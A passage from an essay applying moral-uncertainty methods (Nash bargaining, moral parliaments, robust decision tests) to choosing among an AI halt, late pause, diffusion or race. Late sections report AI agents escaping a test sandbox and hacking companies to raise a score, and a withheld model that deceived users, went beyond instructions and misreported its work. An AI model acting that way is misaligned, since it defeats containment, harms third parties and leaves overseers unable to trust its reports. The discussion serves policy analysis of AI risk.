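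Bostrom has connected his moral parliament to the timing of superintelligence only in passing. Replying to critics, he said that the person-affecting stance might be one caucus in the parliament, and that it can help to study one part of a complicated ethics at a time.

This is a fair defence of the method, and it fits the paper, in which Bostrom proposes looking at the problem through several lenses because a full analysis may be impossible. But a caucus needs to know how much it would lose by accepting another plan, as well as which plan it likes best. In the worked example, the person-affecting delegates could accept diffusion or the race and lose almost nothing. With today's death rates, the race would score 38 for them instead of 96, so they should demand far more before agreeing to it.

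## Bargaining between values, and between the people who hold them

When more than one deal would suit every delegate in a moral parliament, the delegates need a theory of bargaining to choose among them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the vote and base their whole approach on bargaining. They imagine a representative for each moral view and use the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 to work out what the representatives would agree to.

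### The Nash solution

The bargaining starts from a disagreement point, which is the outcome the planner assumes each view would get if the talks failed. A view's gain from a plan is the plan's score minus the view's score at the disagreement point. If *d*ᵢ is that score for view *T*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ is the planner's credence in the view, the Nash solution is the plan *A* with the largest value of

Π [*CW*ᵢ(*A*) − *d*ᵢ]^*p*ᵢ,

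where Π means multiplying over all the views. No representative accepts less than the disagreement point.

Multiplying the parties' gains favours plans that spread them evenly. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare a deal that gives two equally weighted parties gains of 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. The average gain is 4 in both deals, but the product is 16 in the first and 12 in the second.

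In the worked example, suppose each view would get its worst score, 0, if the talks failed. The late pause then gets

75⁰·⁴⁰ × 100⁰·³⁰ × 60⁰·¹⁵ × 50⁰·¹⁵ = 74.4,

and diffusion gets 67.9. The halt and the race both get zero, because the halt is the worst plan on three views and the race is the worst on the longtermist view. The late pause also beats every lottery between the plans.

Like the parliament, this method needs no normalization, and splitting a view into several versions doesn't change its result. For example, multiplying all the longtermist scores by a million would multiply every plan's total by about 251 and leave their ranking the same.

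### What happens if the talks fail

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there may be a strike, and both sides can estimate what it would cost them. Moral views bargain only metaphorically, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that there is any fact about what would happen if they failed to agree (the "disagreement point"). They propose choosing whichever disagreement point makes the theory give satisfactory answers.

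The outcome depends heavily on what is assumed to happen if the parties fail to agree. Suppose the result is a race, which is a realistic guess. The national partialist then gets 100 points without a deal, and no plan can offer more. No deal is possible, so the race goes ahead even though the planner has only 15% credence in the national view, and it would still go ahead if she had 1%.

Like the race, every other plan in the example is some view's favourite, so one representative will refuse to leave whichever plan the planner treats as the default. The next table shows which plan wins from each of several starting points, leaving out lotteries between plans.

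| If the representatives fail to agree | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| Each view gets its worst score among the four plans | Late pause |
| Each view gets its worst score among five plans, including the reckless race | Diffusion |
| A lottery picks one view's favourite plan, with chances equal to the credences | Late pause |
| One particular plan goes ahead | That plan |

The second row shows the same problem that normalization had. The reckless race lowers the worst longtermist score to −300, which makes diffusion's product about 5% larger than the late pause's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt again propose leaving out dominated plans, but that still fails if the patriot ranks the reckless race just above the ordinary one.

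Lloyd argues in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that the lottery in the third row, though seemingly fair, penalizes views that dislike risk. He imagines a donor with 60% credence in a view that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the health view is cautious and values a guaranteed 36% of the money as highly as a 60% chance of all of it. Its representative will settle for less to avoid the lottery, so the Nash solution gives health only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a view should get a smaller share because of its attitude to risk.

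Choosing a disagreement point therefore means deciding what each view is entitled to before bargaining begins. If the planner chooses the race, she gives a veto to everyone who likes the race best. If she chooses the worst scores, she assumes that no view is entitled to anything. She can't sensibly decide by checking which point leads to the right plan, because she is using bargaining to find out which plan is right.

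### Why a compromise can turn into a lottery

In their 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that their own proposal is inferior to at least one version of MEC. One reason is the kind of caution it involves. Maximizing the product of the gains is the same as maximizing

Σ *p*ᵢ × log[*CW*ᵢ(*A*) − *d*ᵢ].

Because of the logarithm, a low score for any view counts heavily against a strategy. But each score is already an average over what might happen, so the rule treats a certain, moderate result for a view the same as a gamble on an extreme result with the same average score.

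Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of James, who can't decide whether to give his money to the poor or to animals. Many people in his position want to split the money, and the Nash solution can support that even when each extra dollar adds the same amount to a view's score. But under the Nash solution, tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause is just as good. Few people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss instead. MEC recommends splitting only if each extra dollar to a cause does less good than the last, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this is the better treatment.

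The AI example has the same defect. If the planner gives all four views 25% credence and measures each view's gains from its worst score, the Nash solution is a lottery with about a 40% chance of the late pause and a 60% chance of diffusion. The lottery scores 71.1, compared with 70.4 for diffusion and 68.9 for the late pause. Few people would call choosing the world's future by lottery a compromise. The planner could forbid lotteries, but she would then need a reason to choose an option that her own rule scores lower than the lottery.

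Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the strongest point in favour of bargaining is that it resists fanaticism, though not completely. A view with very little credence can still prevail if failure to reach a deal would be terrible for the other views and almost harmless for it. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had softened their verdict by 2024, writing that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC but "neither is it clearly inferior".

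### Trades across decisions

Another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objections to bargaining concerns how many decisions the planner considers at once. Jenny, for example, has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and she has an unrelated choice between giving $1 million to reducing extinction risk and giving it to helping homeless people. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell gives the utilitarian score, then the common-sense score.

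| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, and the average result is 0 on both views. If she takes them together, the utilitarian concedes on killing, the common-sense representative concedes on the money, and both get 9.

So the approach gives good advice only when Jenny considers enough decisions together, and ideally she would plan her whole life at once, which nobody can do. MEC doesn't have this problem as long as every view treats the two issues as independent. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that her options are the plans she is capable of deciding on now. She can easily settle two questions together but can't settle everything she will ever do. The rule is sensible, but it makes the right answer depend on how far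 ahead the planner can commit herself, so a government that can bind its successors has more to trade than one that can't.

A planner choosing an AI strategy could trade in the same way, by combining a longer delay with faster longevity medicine. Suppose she must choose between a seven-year pause with a 15% risk and a fifteen-year pause with a 10% risk. She can spend her research budget on medicine, which halves the death rate during the pause, or on safety, which lowers the risk by a further percentage point. Bostrom's model, with the death rates from the worked example, gives these results.

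| Pause | Budget | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Expected remaining years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Safety | 86% | 1,017 |
| 7 years | Medicine | 85% | 1,097 |
| 15 years | Safety | 91% | 888 |
| 15 years | Medicine | 90% | 1,058 |

The longtermist representative wants the long pause and the safety research, while the person-affecting one wants the short pause and the medicine. Tossing a coin for each decision would give them 88% and 1,015 years on average. If the longtermist instead lets the budget go to medicine in return for the long pause, they get 90% and 1,058 years, which is better for both.

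This trade has an advantage that Jenny's lacks, because the medicine makes a longer wait less harmful to the living. With eight more years of waiting, they lose 129 years of life expectancy without the medicine but only 39 with it. The medicine would have to cut the death rate by at least about 40%, which nobody yet knows how to do. Otherwise, the living would do better with the short pause and no medicine. Because the model overstates deaths during a wait, both the harm of the delay and the benefit of the medicine would be smaller in reality.

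Another difficulty is that once the medicine exists, the person-affecting representative has received what the bargain promised and would rather end the pause early. Lloyd thinks the planner should still keep the bargain. He proposes that she imagine the deals the representatives would have made over the whole series of decisions, and act on those deals even if she has already broken part of one.

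However, Lloyd has her work out the terms again whenever her evidence or credences change, so that she isn't ruled by the "dead hand of her past evidence". In one of his examples, a planner has 100 units of money and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later. One representative gives up all say over the first sum in exchange for control of about 75 units of the second, if it arrives. When it does arrive, Lloyd asks what the representatives would have agreed to had they known it was coming, and the 75 units become 55.

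Under this rule, if the medicine failed halfway through the pause, the planner should switch to the length the representatives would have accepted if they had expected the failure. The bets that Wei Dai worried about, in which delegates trade away their influence before they know how large the future could be, would lapse as soon as they learned the size. But the rule also makes insurance less useful, since nobody would pay much for a fire policy if the insurer could recalculate the terms as though everyone had foreseen the fire.

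### Dividing resources by credence

Lloyd and Kaczmarek et al. give each moral view a share of the planner's resources equal to her credence in it. Each view's representative may spend its share as it likes or make contracts with the others. If they make no contract, each spends its own share. This outcome serves as the disagreement point, so there is no need to pick one by its results.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives the example of a donor with 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a person-affecting view. The donor gives 60% of the money to reducing existential risks, including those from AI, and the rest to helping the global poor. Under MEC, all of it could go to reducing existential risks even if the donor had only 1% credence in total utilitarianism. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna appear to divide their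 giving, which amounts to billions of dollars, roughly as Plant's donor does.

Contracts prevent representatives from wasting money on opposing projects. In another case from the same paper, Jane splits her credence equally between a view that favours creating more people and one that favours creating fewer. If each view's representative spent its half of her savings on its first choice, one would fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme, and the two would cancel out. Both representatives prefer buying bed nets against malaria to that outcome, so they agree to spend all the savings on bed nets.

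A planet can't divide its course between moral views the way a person can divide money. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. If a rescuer uses some of the bricks to block each shaft, all the animals die, while doing nothing saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. A partial halt to AI development could fail similarly. If 40% of the world's computing capacity stopped and the rest carried on, longtermists might get little extra safety while everyone else bore the cost of enforcement.

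Splitting the waiting time between the views is no better. Under the different views in the worked example, the best delays are fifty years, seven years, five years and none, and their average, weighted by credence, is about 23 years. But a delay applies to everyone, so people who count only the living would have to wait the full 23 years.

For choices like this, Lloyd replaces the shares of money with lottery tickets. He points out that with many separate units to allocate, holding a lottery for each comes close to dividing them in proportion. If our planner had a thousand planets, the lotteries would assign a halt to about 400 of them, a late pause to about 300, and diffusion and the race to about 150 each. With one planet there is only one draw, and the idea of a fair share loses most of its appeal.

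The representatives can still make a contract before the draw. Their expected scores from the lottery are the same as the delegates' in the moral parliament. Again, only the late pause is better than the lottery for all four, so they agree on it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two ways to proceed if the representatives can't agree. The planner could hold the draw, or she could take the plan most likely to win it. Suppose she has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% that this would violate his rights. A draw gives him a 10% chance of being killed. One of the three authors finds holding the draw plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Taking the plan most likely to win spares him, but in the worked example it would select the halt whenever the representatives made no deal, just as "my favourite option" does.

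Proportional division is more useful once the planner has settled on a course. She can divide the research budget around a late pause, for example, and if superintelligence arrives safely, there will be enormous wealth to share. Views that did badly in the choice of plan could get a larger share of these resources.

Plant considers what stops a view with more credence from overpowering the others when a choice is indivisible. He thinks this would be rare, because the losing view could refuse to cooperate later. That protection depends on a later decision that matters, and the launch of a superintelligence might be the last one.

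### From one planner to a society

Suppose the planner has carefully weighed all four views and decides on the late pause. Other people still disagree with her, and her credences are only her own. As we saw, an equally careful planner who gave each view 25% would choose diffusion under several methods. It isn't clear why either planner should decide for the other.

*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) discusses how an AI system should make decisions for people who disagree, and its distinctions apply equally well to a government. When people disagree about facts, as Ben and Dora do about covert AI projects, their opinions are evidence about the truth. When two friends want different holidays, there is no truth to find, so they need a compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because people could reasonably treat it either way, or apply a moral principle despite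 the dissent. Robinson argues that choosing between these approaches itself involves moral risk.

If our planner treats other people's views as evidence and updates her credences, she will be better informed, but she will still be imposing her own conclusion. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) ask whether moral uncertainty gives a government reason to do more than treat people's views as evidence. They examine the principle, held by public reason liberals, that governments may enforce a law only if they can justify it to every reasonable person.

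One simple argument for the principle is that any reasonable objector might be right, so a government that enforces only laws that no reasonable person rejects will rarely coerce people wrongly. Barrett and Schmidt find this argument inadequate because it leaves out the opposite mistake, failing to enforce a law that morality requires, and doesn't account for how serious each mistake would be.

They offer four considerations that fill some of the gap. A reasonable person's objection to a law makes it more likely that the law is wrong. Public reason liberals may also be right that forcing such a law on people is disrespectful or destroys trust. Many moral views hold that coercion needs a special justification, and no plausible view holds that failing to coerce does. Finally, the test can be easy to pass. A law may pass if everyone finds it tolerable, even if it is nobody's favorite, so the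 laws that fail are those that somebody thinks are very bad.

These considerations count heavily against the halt. Ana objects to it strongly because she thinks it would lead to more than a billion deaths. Barrett and Schmidt add that objections should count for more when they are stronger and when more people share them. They also note that laws people reject tend to provoke resistance and to be less stable. That is especially damaging for a plan that has to survive fifty years of elections.

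The late pause does better, but whether it passes depends on how strict the test is. No view in the worked example ranks it last, so everyone might be able to live with it. Another common test is whether a law is better than no law. The patriot scores the late pause at 60 and the race at 100, and the libertarian scores them at 50 and 60. If having no law means a race, both could say that the pause is worse than no law. This test therefore depends on what would happen without a law, which plays the same role as the disagreement point in bargaining.

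The presumption against coercion also counts less clearly against a ban here than it does against most laws. Not imposing a ban may be only an omission, but it leaves everyone exposed to the risk that some libertarians object to in an AI race.

Barrett and Schmidt don't think the principle can be absolute. They worry about cases where reasonable people disagree over whether a whole group matters, such as animals, foreigners or people in the far future. If the group does matter, the number of victims could be enormous. They refuse to avoid this problem by calling anyone who ignores future people unreasonable, because person-affecting views are serious positions in philosophy. Ana's objection therefore counts. They instead treat public justification as a weighty reason that a government may override when the moral stakes are high enough.

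In the case of AI, this exception could apply so often that the rule would have little effect. Barrett and Schmidt assume MEC and comparable units. The life-years calculation favoured a halt at a credence of only one in 8,000 in longtermism, and public objections seem to carry little weight against stakes of that size. If the planner normalized the views or let them bargain, the far future would no longer outweigh everything else and the objections would matter more. So a planner who claims the exception also relies on a disputed way of comparing moral views, which the people she coerces may reject as well.

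### What real people could trade

Unlike imaginary representatives, real people can consent to a deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the philosopher Toby Ord calls it moral trade when people with different moral views make a deal that each thinks is an improvement. They don't need to agree on credences, or even on what is valuable.

In one obvious trade, people who worry about future generations could pay for research into ageing, and older people could support a longer pause in AI development in return. Neither side would have to trust the other for long if the funders paid year by year and stopped when the pause ended.

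Libertarians might tolerate a ban that covered only the largest training runs, compensated the people it restricted and expired unless legislators renewed it. An expiry date would also reassure longtermists who fear the ban would never end, though it would worry those who think making AI safe might take longer than the ban lasts.

Patriots would want a share of the results. Take the patriot who valued winning the race at 1, living under a rival's superintelligence at 0.2 and catastrophe at 0. If her country had an 80% chance of winning and the race carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing would be worth about 0.67 to her. She should prefer a joint late pause with a 15% risk if her country's share of a success was worth more than about 0.79 to her. An equally confident rival would ask for the same. A treaty could satisfy both if they mainly wanted medicine and wealth, which both countries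 can enjoy, but not if they mainly wanted to be in charge.

Even disagreements about facts can help people make a deal. Ben expects inspectors to find covert AI projects, and Dora expects them to fail. They could agree to a halt that lasts only while inspectors keep finding most of the dummy data centres that the treaty's organizers hide to test them. Each would expect the test to produce the result they want, so both could sign.

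When real parties bargain, the disagreement point is whatever would happen if the talks failed, so a philosopher can no longer stipulate it. Today, failure would probably lead to something close to a race. Governments that expect to win that race have the least reason to make concessions, and a government could strengthen its position by making failure worse for everyone else. Anyone who wants a deal has to offer the likely holdouts enough to agree, or convince them that they would probably lose or that the race is more dangerous than they think.

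Countries with no leading AI developer have little to bargain with unless they supply something the leaders need, such as chips or the machines that make them. Future people have nothing to bargain with. In the planner's imaginary negotiations, longtermism gets 40% of the weight because that is her credence in it. In a real negotiation, future people's influence depends on how much living people are willing to give up for them, so the parties would probably agree on a shorter wait than she would choose.

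## Which plans are acceptable under most views

A planner who can't settle on a decision rule could look for a plan that scores very badly under only a few moral views, rather than for the best plan. Climate planners do something similar with robust decision making, a method developed by Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation. Analysts test each plan against a wide range of possible futures, and they prefer a plan that does tolerably well in most of them to one that does best in the most likely future. They usually use the method for uncertain facts, such as future rainfall, but similar tests work for values.

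### Three tests

The simplest test judges each plan by its worst score on any view. A second test picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan on the same view. In the third, the planner sets a minimum acceptable score and, for each plan, adds up her credence in the views on which the plan reaches it. The table applies all three tests to the worked example.

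| Test | Halt | Late pause | Diffusion | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Credence that accepts the plan, minimum 50 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Minimum 60 | 40% | 85% | 45% | 60% |
| Minimum 80 | 40% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Minimum 100 | 40% | 30% | 15% | 15% |

The first two tests agree because the example gives every view's favourite plan 100 points. Regret is then always 100 minus the score, so the plan with the highest worst score also has the lowest maximum regret. The tests can disagree when the top scores differ. For example, a pessimist might score every plan between 0 and 10, while the other views' scores range from 0 to 100. The pessimist's scores would nearly always be the lowest, so they would largely determine the result of the worst-score test, even though the choice hardly matters to the pessimist. They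 would have little effect on the regret test, because the pessimist's regret can never exceed 10 points.

Both tests leave the late pause and diffusion tied. One way to break the tie is to compare their second-worst scores, which are 60 for the late pause and 50 for diffusion.

Neither test uses the planner's credences. Suppose she gives 1% credence to a strict libertarian view on which imposing any serious risk of death violates rights. The halt scores 100 on this view and the other plans score 0. Every plan now has a worst score of 0, so comparing worst scores no longer favors any plan. She could weight the regrets by credence and add them up, but the plan with the smallest total always maximizes expected choiceworthiness (MEC). For example, the late pause's total regret is 23.5, which is 100 minus its MEC score of 76.5.

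Adding a very bad plan can also change the results of the first two tests. Including the reckless race, which has a 90% risk of catastrophe, raises the ordinary race's score to 75 on the longtermist view. The ordinary race's worst score is then 60, from the libertarian view, and it beats both the late pause and diffusion. A planner who used this test to be cautious would therefore choose to race because a worse plan had been added to the list. Deleting dominated plans first prevents this, but as before, it fails if the patriot ranks the reckless race first.

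The acceptability test uses credences but ignores how far a plan is from the minimum. If the minimum is 50, a view that gives a plan 49 points counts against it as much as one that gives it 0. Views holding all the planner's credence accept diffusion at a minimum of 50, but those accepting it at 51 hold only 45%, because two views give it exactly 50. The late pause still has a clear lead at 60, but it has the least support of any plan at 80. At 100, the test becomes the "my favourite option" rule and selects the halt.

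The planner therefore needs a reason for choosing one minimum over another. A score of 50 only means that a plan is halfway between the worst and best plans available. On the longtermist view, a score of 50 corresponds to a 20% risk of catastrophe in the main example, 1.5% in the low-risk version and 55% in the high-risk version. Hardly anyone who would accept a 1.5% risk would also accept a 55% risk.

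She could use each view's own standard for an acceptable plan. Libertarians already divide plans into permitted and forbidden. But utilitarians usually hold that only the best option is right, so a utilitarian longtermist would accept only the halt. Alternatively, she could accept any plan that is at least as good as what would happen otherwise. If a race would happen otherwise, the patriot accepts only the race. She could also set the minimum for each view at the value, on that view, of the lottery that the moral parliament's delegates expect. Only the late pause meets this minimum on every view, but it is controversial whether the lottery reflects what each view is entitled to.

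### How reliable the pause must be

All these scores assume that the late pause goes as planned. Developers might instead reach the dangerous capability and then refuse to wait, which would turn the plan into a race. If the pause has a probability *h* of holding, its value under range-normalized MEC is

76.5*h* + 52.8(1 − *h*),

while diffusion is worth 71.9. Attempting the pause is better only if

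*h* > (71.9 − 52.8) / (76.5 − 52.8),

or about 81%.

This figure depends on what happens when a plan fails.

| Assumption | How likely the pause must be to hold |
|---|---|
| A failed pause becomes the ordinary race | 81% |
| The same, with variance normalization | 82% |
| A failed pause becomes a hastier race, with a 35% risk | 88% |
| Diffusion also has a 10% chance of becoming a race | 73% |
| A failed pause becomes diffusion | Any chance is enough |
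| All four views get equal credence | Even certainty is not enough |

(The third row leaves the national and libertarian scores unchanged.)

The fourth row is probably the fairest comparison, because diffusion could also turn into a race if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly.

The views differ over how reliable the pause must be. A longtermist prefers attempting it to diffusion if it has at least a 67% chance of holding, and for someone who counts only living people the threshold is about 50%. The patriot prefers the attempt however likely it is to fail, because she likes the race even better than the pause. The libertarian always prefers diffusion.

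An unreliable pause can do better than a reliable one on the worst-score test. If the pause has an 80% chance of holding, its average score is 60 for longtermists and 52 for libertarians, who would rather race than pause. Its worst score is then 52, while a pause that is certain to hold has a worst score of 50. This is a reason to distrust the test, since nobody would deliberately make a pause less reliable to get a better compromise.

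### How pauses go wrong

Nobody has good data on whether a pause like this would hold. Bostrom lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of superintelligence. Some of these harms could happen without a pause. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warning lose credibility. A campaign can also draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify competition between countries. Some campaigners may become violent, and AI companies may unite in opposition, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

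If a pause happens, its rules may add paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the real danger. An exemption for national security would move the work into the military, where Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight, a greater risk of coups and perhaps less competent alignment work. Without an exemption, work may continue in other countries or underground. The parties to a treaty may cheat, or go to war because they suspect each other of cheating.

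A long pause can also do damage. Bostrom mentions recession and a gloomier public that sees life as a struggle over fixed resources. The world also stays exposed to risks from existing AI systems and to other dangers that better systems might have reduced. The agency enforcing the pause may become totalitarian, unused hardware and algorithms may pile up, and the pause may then never end.

A late pause of a few months would avoid much of this last group, because it would leave little time for hardware to accumulate or for a new agency to entrench itself. But it would be more vulnerable to cheating, since everyone would know by then that the system could be built.

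Bostrom's list also includes pausing too early. If people conclude that the first pause was pointless, they will be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. Supporters of a halt and of a late pause may therefore hinder each other. In the worked example, if a failed attempt at a halt reduced the late pause's chance of holding from 85% to 75%, the late pause would go from slightly better than diffusion to slightly worse.

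Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign could help, for instance by attracting money for safety research from people who see such research as a milder alternative.

### Who would do the pausing

The form of a pause affects whether it holds and whether it ends. Bostrom considers three forms. In the first, a company ahead of its rivals uses its lead for safety work. This requires no treaty or new agency, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up, unless the rival can be persuaded to wait too. But Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months at most and says it isn't clear who has it. At the rate of safety progress he assumes for the period just after the capability arrives, using a three-month lead for safety work would cut a 20% risk to about 15%. That reduction is worth having, but three months is far shorter than the seven-year delay in the worked example.

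In the second form, one government imposes a moratorium, which can last longer but increases the risks of bureaucracy, militarization and coups by people already in power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials introduce it for practical reasons than if a mass movement makes the idea of superintelligence shameful.

The third form is an international ban. Good inspections would keep the work from moving into secret military projects, but a ban that worked everywhere would leave nowhere for development to continue. The pauses most likely to hold may therefore also be the most likely to become permanent. In the worked example, a 6% chance of permanence is enough to cancel the late pause's advantage over diffusion on the longtermist view.

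A more modest agreement might avoid some of these problems. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

Support for a way to slow AI development grew quickly in 2026. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes OpenAI's proposal for an international body that could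 slow development when necessary.

The July statement asks the American government to help develop the tools for controlling the pace of AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it doesn't call for a stop. The signatories acknowledge that no company can realistically slow down alone. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but anyone who slows down alone loses. American companies and officials also fear that China would take the lead. Even a joint pause could cause legal trouble, because competition authorities are suspicious of agreements between rivals. Lawfare notes that the possibility of an investigation can be enough to deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety.

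### The case that a middle course keeps most of the danger

Supporters of a halt can object that the late pause, though a compromise in how long people wait, may be nearly as dangerous as the race. In the worked example, the late pause carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for the race and 10% for the halt. But people like Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is far greater. In the high-risk version, the late pause lowers the risk only from 90% to 80%, while the halt lowers it to 20%.

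The late pause also requires someone to build the dangerous system and keep it confined while researchers study it. Axios reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full extent of the risk.

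This is an awkward precedent for a plan that relies on testing the finished system for most of its safety. A supporter of the late pause could reply that developers learn to build better containment from accidents with weaker systems, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened the isolation of its research systems. But a superintelligence would presumably be much better at escaping, and the developers might not get a second chance.

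*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* makes another version of the objection. It lists eight problem that solving alignment would leave open, and argues that failing on even one could make the future catastrophically bad. If a late pause gave people a 90% chance of solving each problem, and the chances were independent, they would have only a 43% chance of solving all eight. The real chance would probably be higher, since a society that handled one of these problems well would probably be better at the rest. People would also have to solve all eight during a long halt, and more time wouldn't by itself prevent coups.

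One reader of the essay, who was lobbying Congress for a ban, disagreed that a halt is the less realistic plan. The reader argued that big political demands often seem impossible until they suddenly become the consensus. That does happen, but people remember the demands that succeeded better than the ones that failed.

Much of this dispute is about how large the risks are, and no method of combining values can settle that. A planner who believed the high-risk figures should not choose the late pause just because it conflicts with the fewest moral views.

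### A release that one company held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) adds that it was worse than its predecessor in both respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

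Here the people in charge did act on their safety tests, as any late pause would require. They gave up releasing a model that was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

It is much weaker evidence that companies could pause together. OpenAI held back one product but kept developing others that it expected to be even more capable. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so its customers already had new models. The decision also didn't require rivals to agree to anything or inspectors to check that they had complied.

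OpenAI also had business reasons to be careful, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. A late pause would be harder because the company would have to hold back a system that seemed to work well and was worth far more than any existing product.

OpenAI's response to the July break-ins is a closer precedent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had been forced to pause its own model training. That interrupted development itself, but it was one company's reaction to an accident it had already had.

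In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems it can't make sufficiently safe. Lehane also writes that efforts inside individual companies won't be enough and asks for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

### Measures that several plans share

A planner who isn't sure which plan to choose can still begin with measures that would be useful under more than one.

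| Measure | Halt | Late pause | Diffusion | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | Protects people during a long wait | Limits the damage if the pause fails | Is central to the plan | Limits misuse of what the racers build |
| Security | Keeps existing models from being stolen | Keeps the finished system from being stolen | Protects hospitals, banks and power grids | Protects the leader's advantage |
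| Testing | Helps decide when the halt can end | Helps decide when to launch | Finds faults before wide use | Finds systems too unreliable to use |
| Verification | Detects secret projects | Confirms that rivals are waiting too | Has little use | Helps mainly in watching rivals |

Resilience probably attracts the fewest objections. One example is a California bill that would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, making it harder to order the ingredients of a biological weapon. OpenAI announced its support for the bill in September. Screening protects people alive now and lowers at least one risk to future generations. A libertarian might object to the mandate, but it is easier to defend than most because it targets people who intend to harm others. Longtermists might object that money spent on resilience to smaller disasters does little to reduce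 the risks from superintelligence.

Security is more divisive than it seems. Libertarians accept a company guarding its own property but may object if the state does it instead. Patriots in countries without a leading developer might prefer leaks, which would help their countries catch up. Supporters of diffusion will resist any security rule that restricts models anyone can download. Lehane tries to avoid that conflict by limiting the strictest requirements to the few companies with the most capable systems.

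For someone who counts only people alive today, testing is worthwhile as long as it is quick. By Ana's earlier estimate, a month of delay is justified if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 1,700. Patriots will object if only their own country has to test, and libertarians will object if building anything requires a licence. Supporters of a halt may fear that a passed test will create false confidence.

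That fear is reasonable, since the tests are still primitive. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to document a system's safety before continuing certain frontier training runs. Ideally they would present the kind of structured argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI admits that this is hard to do rigorously for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal rules on a related point, that they go into much less detail about measurements, danger thresholds and assessors than about overriding state law. The rules depend on all three, and most of the work on them has yet to be done.

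Verification is the hardest to agree on. Longtermists have the strongest reason to want it, because a halt or a long pause does little good if others cheat. Patriots should want it too if their country is likely to lose the race, but they may oppose it if their country is likely to win, partly because inspectors could steal secrets and partly because good inspections would remove the best excuse for refusing a treaty. Libertarians might tolerate visits to a few enormous data centres but not searches of private computers. People who count only the living don't object to inspections themselves, but they may worry that a pause that is easy to enforce will last too long.

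The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people support the same measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Such agreements can be fragile if the measure also affects which plan wins. Lehane argues that strong safeguards will help America lead because people won't adopt technology they don't trust, and a patriot could support mandatory testing for that reason. A supporter of the halt might vote for the same law hoping that companies would fail the tests and have to stop, and the two would disagree as soon as the first results came in.

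## Keeping the choice open while moral and factual evidence comes in

A planner can begin with measures that several plans share, which delays her main decision and gives her time to learn. Inspectors may or may not find covert AI projects, and philosophers may find a flaw in an argument she was relying on. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely such evidence is to change her plan and how much harm the delay causes.

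### What an answer would be worth

Suppose she takes only Ana's and Ben's views seriously, with 60% credence in Ana's and 40% in Ben's. As before, building now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a thirty-year halt cuts it to 2%. She scores the options from 0 to 100 on each view. Building scores 100 on Ana's view and 0 on Ben's, while the halt scores 0 on Ana's and 100 on Ben's. If she has to decide today, she builds, and her expected score is 60.

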